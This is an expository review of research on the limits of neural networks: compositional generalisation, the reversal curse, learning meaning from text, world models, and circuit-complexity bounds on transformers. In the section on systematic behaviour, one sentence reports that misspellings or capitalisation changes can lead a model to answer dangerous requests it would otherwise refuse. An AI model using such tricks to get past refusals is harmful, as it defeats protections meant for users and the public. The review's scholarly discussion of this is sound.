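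Five years after SCAN appeared, GPT-3 scored 99.7% on it without any training on the task, using a method called *least-to-most prompting*. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports this score for every version of the test, including the one with longer sequences. With an ordinary prompt, the same model scored 16.7% on one of the harder versions, according to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024).

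The method has two stages. The prompt first shows the model how to break a command into simpler ones, so that "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model then translates these in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) says that 8 examples are enough for the first stage and 14 for the second.

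The jump from 16.7% to 99.7% refutes the claim that this architecture could not handle new combinations or longer sequences in SCAN. Some researchers take the jump as a sign that the ability is fragile and not a real competence. The prompt did supply part of the solution, since its examples show how to take a command apart. But the model still had to apply the method to thousands of combinations that were not in the prompt, and it did so almost without error. As with GPT-4o and the letters in "strawberry", the low score measured only one way of using the model.

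### Practice at combining words

In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a training method called *meta-learning for compositionality* in *Nature* and said that it met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The method trains an ordinary transformer on many small invented languages. In one, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the previous item three times", so "fep blicket" would mean three red discs. Each training item contains some phrases with their meanings and one phrase without, and the model has to supply the missing meaning.

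In the main test, one colour word appears in the examples only by itself, and the model has to interpret it in combination with other words. The model's weights do not change during the test, so it has to infer the language from those examples. Lake and Baroni gave people the same task and reported that the model did at least as well. GPT-4, without this special training, scored 58%.

Two groups then examined the model more closely. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic on 100 new phrases, each with every possible assignment of words to colours. The model was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one phrase that it often failed, its accuracy was 62% when the word held back meant green but 16% when it meant yellow, although the colour should make no difference to anyone who has grasped the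 rule.

The model was also limited to the output lengths it was trained on, which ranged from two to eight discs. It could not learn an operation that repeated a disc nine times, or one that left a single disc unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new model without any operations of length four, it could not reliably handle that length either, although its training included shorter and longer ones.

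Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that the original validation set was less novel than it looked. In 179 of its 200 languages, the combination of operations had already occurred in training with different words and colours. Even so, the model answered only 41% of the questions correctly in its worst language, where it confused the words for "twice" and "thrice".

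These findings are strong evidence against Lake and Baroni's description of their model, but much weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because they come from a small network trained in one narrow way. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases. They expect people to do better than the network, which seems right, because an adult who can repeat a disc eight times can almost certainly repeat it nine times.

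### Facts that run one way

Larger models have shown a gap that looks even more like the ones Fodor and Pylyshyn described. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" do not learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, then paired them at random so that no model could already know the answers. The training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and always put the description first for others. The trained models could answer questions that followed the order of the training sentence, but not questions in the opposite order.

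The reversal curse differs somewhat from the failure that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. They were concerned with the ability to think that the girl loves John, whether or not she does. A model with the reversal curse understands a question about who directed the film, and can usually answer it if the original sentence is in its prompt, but it cannot retrieve the fact when training stored it only in the other direction. Marcus had described a failure closer to the reversal curse in 2001, in which a network designed to learn family relationships could learn that Dweezil is Moon's sibling without inferring that Moon is Dweezil's.

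*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. When a text gives a name before its description, a model learning to predict the next token is trained to produce the description from the name, but not the reverse. More text does not remove the problem, because most facts are rare and many will occur in only one order.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and similar strings intact. These models did far better than standard ones on reversed questions when both used the same amount of computation, and better on ordinary tests when both used the same amount of data.

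Reverse training changes the data but not the transformer, so the reversal curse was a learnability limit that depended on the training method. But because reverse training gives the model both directions, its success does not show that the model infers one from the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly compare it to the connectionist who adds a partner for every node by hand.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

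The two most direct recent assessments reach opposite conclusions. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that the 1988 challenge still stands. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern networks match people on the kinds of evidence that once favoured symbols. Lake also co-wrote the SCAN paper, which found that networks fell short.

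Griffiths and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from large language models. These models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, such as a proof that there are infinitely many primes in the style of Shakespeare. They also write code in programming languages, which are symbol systems by design. Even for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, about 67% of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Griffiths and colleagues also note that a misspelling or a change in capital letters can make a model answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse, and that models sometimes let what is common in their training data override a rule. But people are not perfectly systematic either, since they too tend to judge an argument valid when they believe its conclusion.

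The claim that neural networks cannot behave systematically has been refuted. Still, small networks trained from scratch on narrow data often learn something less general than the rule their designers had in mind, and Griffiths and colleagues agree that even perfectly systematic training data does not prevent this. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude more broadly that current networks with generic architectures do not behave systematically. That conclusion assumes that what holds for their small model also holds for large ones, which their experiments do not show.

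Their main point, however, is that the original debate was never about behaviour. They imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would let a speaker behave with perfect systematicity. But if every speaker had all four sentences, the list would not explain why nobody had only three. A theory in which the sentences share the parts a, b and R would explain it.

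Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem a mind has to solve, while networks describe how the mind solves it. They point out that people and language models both learn from data shaped by symbolic systems. This suggests a possible answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism. The same nouns appear as subjects and as objects in ordinary text, and a network that learns to predict enough text may do so most efficiently with reusable parts. The answer is incomplete because it would not explain systematic thought in animals, which have no language to learn from.

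Vegner and colleagues think researchers need to look inside the models, because test scores alone cannot show which representations a network has. Gray did this for two very small transformers, but doing it for a large language model is much harder. If researchers found reusable parts that drive a large model's behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders could say that the network implements a symbol system, as the dilemma allows. If they found systematic behaviour without such parts, Vegner and colleagues say, that would overcome the challenge. Griffiths and colleagues expect an answer in between, and philosophers have not agreed on when one system counts as implementing another. On this reading, the argument is undecided because the parties disagree on what would settle it, but no answer would change what the model can already do.

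## Meaning and knowledge of the world from text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, regardless of the kind of language model or the amount of text. Unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about how a network represents what it has learned, this is a claim about training data, so other kinds of data might remove the limit without any change to the network.

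### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth, and *meaning* as the relation between forms and the *communicative intents* people use them to convey. Intents are about something outside language, as when someone says "Open the window!" and wants something to happen to a window. Text contains the forms but not the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a learner who has only text cannot work out how the two are related.

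In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but over time it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it cannot build the catapult. But it can write "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, because the task requires connecting words with real things.

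An octopus that cannot connect words with things would not necessarily give bad advice. It might have learned general rules from the messages, for example that long, pointed objects keep animals at a distance, and be able to apply them to a message it has never seen. Bender and Koller overlook this possibility when they argue that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say.

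Bender and Koller also cite research showing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. But television has pictures as well as words, so this is better evidence that children need interaction than that text lacks something.

### Bears and sums

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with a bear attack. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another was to hold the sticks overhead, which would stop the victim's heart and remove all fear. They also had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

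GPT-3, released the same year, was also trained only to predict text. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition in one test after seeing some worked examples, which refutes the claim about sums. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about the bear, typically telling the victim not to run, to back away slowly and to use the sticks to look bigger. The change was gradual. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) found that GPT-3 had become much less prone to bizarre answers in two years and that its remaining errors were subtler.

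Bender and Koller need not accept the bear example as a refutation. Advice about bears is common in text, so a model may be repeating it, and Bender and Koller had predicted failure only on a "sufficiently sensitive" test. Chatbots also learn from more than text. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022) quotes OpenAI as saying that about 40 contractors labelled training data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions better. Bender and Koller had already acknowledged that some kinds of labelled data could teach a model something about meaning.

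Bender and Koller could also say that a model that answers "eight" has still not connected the word with eight of anything. No test answer could refute that, because it follows from their definition of meaning. But then the argument can no longer be used to predict what a model will fail to do. They came close to accepting this for translation. They said that if models trained on unpaired texts in two languages came to translate as well as other models, one might have to conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding.

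### Meaning from relations

The main reply is that meaning lies partly in the relations between concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that knowing what a word means depends largely on knowing how its concept relates to others, and that many words don't refer to any object. Text contains many such relations, so the octopus can learn from it that coconuts grow on palms, are hard and round, and hurt when they fall on someone.

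Bender and Koller thought that similarity between words was only a weak reflection of meaning. They imagined a model trained on English text and a separate set of photographs. They wrote that asking it how many dogs in a picture were jumping would be "ridiculous", because nothing in its training connected the words to the photographs.

Recent experiments suggest that the text and the pictures themselves provide much of the connection. If "dog" is related to "cat" and "bus" roughly as pictures of dogs are related to pictures of cats and buses, someone could match words to pictures by comparing the two patterns, much as one could label the cities on a blank map using a table of the distances between them. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, reran a method that does this. One model turned images into vectors, and another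 turned captions of different images into vectors. The method then searched for the *rotation*, a turn that leaves all distances unchanged, that best aligned the two sets of vectors.

With the language model Qwen3-8B on the text side, this was enough to name the object in 83.4% of pictures on a ten-category test, where guessing would score 10%. On a 100-category test, the right name was among the top five answers 47.6% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. A much smaller model trained to predict the next token scored only 25.5% on the ten-category test. The images and captions came from the same collection, and naming objects is easier than counting jumping dogs, but the octopus could probably identify the coconut if it had enough photographs of the island.

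*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that such a match can affect what a model does. The researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the representation of part of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. That model then reported that the object named by the word was in that part of the image. The rotation also worked for words not used to find it. But *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that text models and vision models still agree with each other much less than two models of the same kind do.

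### A board inside the network

A related criticism is that a model trained to predict sequences learns only which items tend to follow others, and nothing about the process that produces the sequences. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the board game Othello. A player places a disc and flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's own, so the legal moves depend on all the earlier moves.

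Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, such as "E3", with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. Illegal moves made up 93.29% of the model's top predictions before training and 0.01% afterwards. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

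They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training a *probe*, a second small network, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe's error rate was as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a probe of an untrained Othello-GPT. The error rate of a simpler, linear probe never fell below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe works well if it is trained to label discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white.

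A probe might find information that the network does not use. To check, Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's internal activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the work with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

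These experiments refute the claim that predicting sequences can teach a network only surface statistics. They do not show that a language model represents a kitchen as well as an Othello model represents the board, because the moves of an Othello game determine the whole board, while a recipe leaves out most of what is in the room. A model can also predict well with a poor internal map. Jiang (2026), in *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a 2024 study of a model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave reasonable routes but did badly when it had to make a detour.

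### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks text leaves out too much of the physical world. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun gave the example that when someone pushes a table, an object on it obviously moves too. LeCun believed no text explained this, and said even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

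GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released later that year, could answer that the object would move with the table. Most of its training text was older than the interview, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from LeCun. Either people had written down more obvious facts than LeCun thought, or the model could infer them from what people had written. Jiang gives a similar example in which a glass is knocked off a table. A small child says that it breaks, while a chatbot produces several hundred words on potential energy and stress waves. The chatbot's answer is tiresome, but it does not show that the model lacks knowledge of the physics.

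By 2026 LeCun had left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds *world models*, systems meant to predict what will happen in the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in July LeCun called language models useful but no route to real intelligence. In November LeCun supported this with a calculation, which Yang (2026) reports in *Training AI on Text Alone Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence*:

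- **Text:** 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, make 60 to 90 terabytes. This is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet.
- **Sight:** a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. At 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, that makes about 115 terabytes.

LeCun rounds the amount of data that a small child and a language model have each received to 100 terabytes, and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion does not follow, because roughly equal amounts of data cannot explain why the child understands the world better.

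Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who looks at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by this count, more than the text of several thousand books. LeCun has replied to this kind of objection that repetition is useful, because a learner can only find regularities in data that repeats. If so, the value of the data depends on its structure, not its size. People born blind receive almost none of these 115 terabytes, yet they grow up to reason well about tables. They do touch things and move around, so their case does not rule out the weaker claim that a learner needs some contact with the world.

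### A small encoder and a large language model

On 29 October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero released the study that includes the picture-matching test above. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, quotes an AI influencer's reaction to it: "Yann LeCun was right". The study's main result concerns a text model with 109 million parameters that learned to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same scene, instead of learning to predict the next token.

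Balestriero and LeCun compared the small model's vectors with those of a vision model on 1,024 captioned images. For each image and its caption, they listed the ten most similar images and the ten most similar captions, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The small model scored 0.184, meaning that nearly two of the ten matched on average. Chance would give about 0.01. A model of the same size, trained on the same texts to predict the next token, scored 0.111, and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154.

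This is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn which scenes resemble each other. The winning model also learned from text alone, so the result does not show that text lacks the information. Balestriero and LeCun's main caveat is that an image-captioning system wrote two of the three texts for each image, so knowledge from pictures entered the training data as words. In a smaller comparison, replacing these captions with paraphrases of the original web text lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Balestriero and LeCun also tested how well their models could name objects and caption pictures and video clips, but none of their tests required a model to predict what a falling glass will do.

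### Robots, cars and models that see

LeCun also points to robots and self-driving cars as evidence. According to ITHome's *Next-Generation AI Must Understand the Real World* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that nobody had built a robot that can do tasks without training for them, or a *Level 5* car, which can drive itself anywhere a person could. A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in a few hours of practice. LeCun accepted that language models are very good at programming and mathematics.

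The facts are broadly right. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020 and has expanded to other American cities, but its cars are Level 4 because they keep to areas the company has prepared for. Home robots are further behind. When 1X opened orders for its Neo robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Wenhui Daily's *Will AI's Next Battleground Produce Human Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, called poor generalisation the biggest bottleneck in the field.

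But these machines are weak evidence about what can be learned from text. Self-driving cars learn from huge amounts of camera and sensor data but still fall short of Level 5. If anything, that suggests seeing the world is not enough either. The teenager has also had about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving before the first driving lesson.

Few leading models now learn from text alone. Many also train on images, and some on sound and video. Bender and Koller allowed that such data could teach a model meaning. They also argued that a model that had only read Java code could not learn to run it, but that tests stating what a program should output would provide some of the missing information. Reasoning models train on this kind of signal when developers reward them for code that passes its tests. Bender and Koller's argument therefore still covers a model like the original GPT-3,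 but hardly any of the systems people use today.

LeCun's claim about text is similarly narrow, but he also objects to the way many models learn from video. According to Leiphone's transcript of a September 2026 talk, he dismissed predicting pixels as the wrong problem. He proposes instead that models predict a more abstract description of what comes next, leaving out details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. The comparison between a child's eyes and the internet's text does not support this claim about training methods, because a model that trains on video can receive far more than 115 terabytes.

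## Proved limits of a single transformer pass

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, question how much a transformer can compute before it answers, whereas LeCun's argument is about what language models learn from. Their argument is better supported than the ones about systematicity and meaning because they have proofs. But the proofs concern a single forward pass, in which the number of layers stays the same however long the input is.

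### Five books on a shelf

Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and each instruction in a list is to swap the books in two places. Swapping places 1 and 3 gives CBADE. Swapping 2 and 5 then gives CEADB, and swapping 1 and 2 gives ECADB. A person can follow a list of any length by remembering only the current order, which is one of 120 possibilities.

A transformer that answers directly cannot work through the list this way. Each layer processes all the instructions at once, and only later layers can use its results. If each layer carried out one swap, a long list would use up all the layers. A better method is to merge instructions in pairs. The first round combines instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and so on. The next round merges those rearrangements in the same way. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps, and 20 for about a million.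 The number of rounds therefore grows very slowly as the list gets longer, but the number of layers is fixed.

Some tasks have a shortcut that avoids this growth. For parity, a transformer can count all the ones at once and check whether the total is odd or even. Counting also gives a shortcut for rearranging four or fewer books. With five, the rearrangements can't be broken down into counting steps, and nobody has found a shortcut.

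This makes five objects the standard test case. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other task in the same family, in which something moves step by step among a fixed set of states, can be converted into tracking five objects. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that following the pieces on a chessboard from a list of moves is just as hard, provided the game can go on indefinitely.

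### Three classes of circuit

Theorists make the idea of a shortcut precise with *circuits*, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output. A circuit's *depth* is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another. In the three classes considered here, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

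- **AC0** circuits have the same depth for every input length. They use AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- **TC0** circuits also have a fixed depth, but they can use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- **NC1** circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, like the rounds of merging.

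The circuit classes AC0, TC0 and NC1 are ordered so that each can do everything the one before it can. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. TC0 circuits can compute it by counting, much as the Gamba machine did. NC1 circuits can track five objects through a series of swaps by merging the swaps in pairs. Most theorists believe that TC0 circuits cannot track the objects by any method, which is equivalent to the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different classes.

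### Hahn's proof and the TC0 bound

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proofs that transformers have limits of this kind. The journal version, published in 2020, contains the parity result that Hahn and Rofin later revisited. The strongest theorem assumes *hard attention*, in which each attention calculation uses only the highest-scoring position.

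The proof takes any such transformer and fixes a small fraction of the input bits at values that score so highly that attention in the first layer gives no weight to almost all the other bits. Repeating this for each layer makes the output depend on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is, so on a long enough string some remaining bit has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so one of the two answers is wrong. A similar proof shows that hard attention cannot check whether the brackets in a long string match.

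Real transformers use *soft attention*, a weighted average over all positions. For these, Hahn proved only that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the final result by an amount proportional to 1/n. On long strings, the transformer must therefore give nearly the same probabilities whether the number of ones is odd or even, though the more probable answer could still be right. Hahn noted that proving a result as strong as the one for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. He also noted that for any maximum length, some transformer makes no mistakes up to that length, so his results may not be conclusive evidence of practical limits.

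Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a TC0 circuit can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, even with soft attention. A transformer layer only adds, multiplies, divides, compares and exponentiates numbers, and threshold circuits can do all of this in a fixed depth, even when adding up one number for every position. A fixed number of layers therefore needs only a fixed total depth.

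The proof assumes that the number of bits in each value grows at most with the logarithm of the input length. For example, eleven bits are enough to number all 2,048 positions in GPT-3's input. Real transformers use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so on very long inputs the assumption allows more bits than they have. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that the bound holds even if the number of bits grows as any fixed power of the input length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of bits and rounding after every addition can do no more than AC0 circuits.

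The TC0 bound doesn't depend on any conjecture, but most of the conclusions people draw from it do, because they also require the task to lie outside TC0, which is usually only conjectured. The table uses three larger classes. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, NP contains those whose solutions it can check that quickly, and NL lies between NC1 and P.

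| Task that a single pass cannot do at every length | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Parity, with hard attention | None |
| Tracking five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Working out whether a logical formula made of true and false statements is true | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding out whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence | TC0 ≠ P |
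| Deciding whether some choice of true and false makes a formula with variables true | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix (like the determinant, but without minus signs) | None |

The last row combines two results. As Merrill and Sabharwal mention, Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent if a sufficiently simple recipe generates the circuits for all input lengths. Chiang's bound places transformers among these circuits.

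### From unlimited inputs to real ones

All of these results concern inputs of unlimited length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that real transformers have a maximum input length, for example 256,000 tokens. Merging 256,000 swaps in pairs takes 18 rounds. GPT-3 had 96 layers, or about five for each round, so there are probably weights that would let a model track five books over any list that fits in the window. If a large model fails on a list of 50 swaps, the TC0 bound is unlikely to be the reason.

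The circuit bounds do not rule out adding numbers with several digits in a single pass, although *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that transformers with a fixed depth and precision cannot do this unless they write intermediate steps. Chiang lists addition among the operations possible in a fixed depth, even without majority gates. The paper also cites low scores on hard mathematics, such as 29.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the top tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, as a sign that discrete reasoning is intrinsically difficult. But GPT-5.2 Pro is a reasoning model, so limits on a single pass do not apply to its answers, and newer models have scored far higher on FrontierMath.

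Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Since this parallelism makes training at huge scale practical, they saw a possible weakness in the whole strategy of scaling up. However, language models routinely read their own earlier output, and Merrill and Sabharwal wrote that a transformer that can do this falls outside the formal setup of their theorem.

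### One more pass for every written token

With chain of thought, a model can write down the order of the books after each swap. To produce CEADB, it needs only the previous order, CBADE, and the instruction to swap places 2 and 5. Each step stays this small however many swaps there are. For a thousand swaps, the model writes a thousand orders and makes at least one full pass through its layers for each.

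Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. For an input of 1,000 tokens, their results look roughly like this:

- **About 10 tokens** (the logarithm of the input length) add little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem for which so few would help.
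- **About 1,000 tokens** (in proportion to the input) are enough to track five objects, or to imitate any other machine with a fixed number of states.
- **About a million tokens** (the square of the input length) are enough to find out whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links.

If the number of tokens they write can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a general-purpose computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. The proof assumes a somewhat idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual normalisation.

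Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. Such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can if it writes T tokens. They also trained transformers on rearranging five objects and on two other tasks that seem to require many sequential steps. A few layers were enough with chain of thought, but without it the networks needed a great many layers or failed. A fourth task, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, can be done in parallel, and one layer was enough for its simplest case, parity.

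Transformers that generate a chain of tokens still have limits. An ordinary computer can reproduce a chain of t tokens on an input of length n in about t² + n² steps, so any problem that takes longer than that needs a longer chain. If P and NP are different, no chain whose length is a fixed power of the input length is enough for the hardest problems in NP. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be impractical, since even the square of a long input's length is a very large number of tokens. But ordinary computers face nearly the same limits, so these limits are no reason to expect less of transformers than of other programs.

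A transformer can also add steps without writing them out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes *looped* transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. With as many repetitions as chain of thought has steps, they can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can.

It is less clear that training will find such solutions. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked which chains of thought a transformer can learn from short examples and extend correctly to much longer ones. For an idealised learner with a fixed set of tokens, they proved that success is guaranteed only on problems in TC0, so chain of thought loses its theoretical advantage in this setting.

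One obstacle is finding the latest value in a long record. A long record of book orders repeats the same five letters, and a method that finds the latest order in short records may fail on long ones. Kraus and colleagues address this by giving each memory location its own label, which they call a *signpost*, and by having the model write down only what changed. If the number of labels can grow with the problem, their idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length.

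In experiments, transformers trained from scratch with ordinary chains of thought failed on longer versions of parity, formula evaluation and rearrangement, and the new format helped. It also improved the answers of three existing language models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the format of the chain matters a good deal. But the theorem concerns guaranteed success at lengths far beyond those in training, and a model can do well at the lengths people use without that guarantee.

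### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

The TC0 bound is one of several theories of what a single pass can do, and these theories often conflict. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) used seven of them to classify 19 tasks as easy or hard, then tested real transformers on those tasks. They included finding the majority value in a string of bits, looking up the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in networks.

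There were three kinds of experiment:

- **Same length:** They trained small four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples and tested them on new inputs of the same length, from 8 to 256.
- **Longer inputs:** They trained transformers on lengths of up to 32 and tested them on lengths of up to 256. They tried 27 designs, combining three sizes with nine ways of representing position.
- **Language models:** They gave the tasks to five existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning turned off.

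They graded a task as easy if at least one model still solved it at the greatest length. Solving a task meant scoring at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect, except for adding numbers and matching brackets, where it meant getting at least 90% of the answers completely right. The table shows how many tasks each theory classified correctly. The last row, added for comparison, shows the score for calling every task hard.

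| Theory | Main idea | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | A pass can count how many earlier symbols meet a condition | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | Hard attention can detect the order of symbols but cannot count in cycles | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Fixed-depth circuits without majority gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | Only a little information can pass from earlier text to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
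| TC0 | Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | Many computers exchange short messages in a few rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | Training fails if changing almost any single bit changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | | 11 | 10 | 15 |

No theory did well in every experiment. On longer inputs, only C-RASP and Sensitivity beat the blanket answer of "hard" for every task. Sensitivity covers just six of those tasks, and the blanket answer is right for two of the six. On language models, no theory beat the blanket answer. TC0, the best-known bound, never beat it in any experiment. The TC0 theorem covers only what transformers cannot do, so these results don't contradict it. It rules out just two of the 19 tasks, both about finding paths, and nobody has proved that the other 17 are easy.

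Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of "hard" were much more reliable than predictions of "easy". In the same-length experiment, across all seven theories, 34 of 40 predictions of "hard" were right, compared with 47 of 83 predictions of "easy". Part of the gap exists because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. But "easy" often means only that someone could set suitable weights by hand, or that no theorem rules out the task, and neither implies that training will succeed.

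Several predictions that a task would be hard for transformers failed because the theory left out something that real attention does. Theories based on hard attention leave out counting, so they imply that transformers cannot find the majority value, but the small transformers learned to do so and continued to succeed at eight times the training length. C-RASP allows counting but not attention that depends on the content of the text, so it classifies as hard the task of finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and reporting the symbol after it. Transformers learned this task too, and 5 of the 27 designs succeeded at every length.

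A theory can also correctly predict that a task is hard, but for the wrong reason, as with parity. The small transformers failed on strings of eight bits. There are only 256 such strings, so each occurred about 256 times in the largest training set, yet accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs, where guessing would give 50%. A limit that appears only on very long strings cannot explain this failure. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is training, and that Hahn and Rofin's account, in which parity requires extreme sensitivity to every bit, comes closest to explaining the failure. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP also classify parity as hard, but because of limits on what a transformer can express.

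Training was also the obstacle in other tasks. Small transformers could not learn to tell whether a given link appeared in a list when they received feedback only on the final answer. They learned to do so when the question came before the list and they received feedback on every link. They also failed to find paths in networks of eight points. Every theory that covers this task implies that failure, but eight points are far too few for the circuit bounds to explain it.

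Without reasoning, the language models reliably solved only two of the 17 tasks: checking whether all or any of the bits in a string were 1, and finding a link in a list. They failed to find the majority value on long inputs, but much smaller transformers trained for that task succeeded, so the architecture does not cause this failure.

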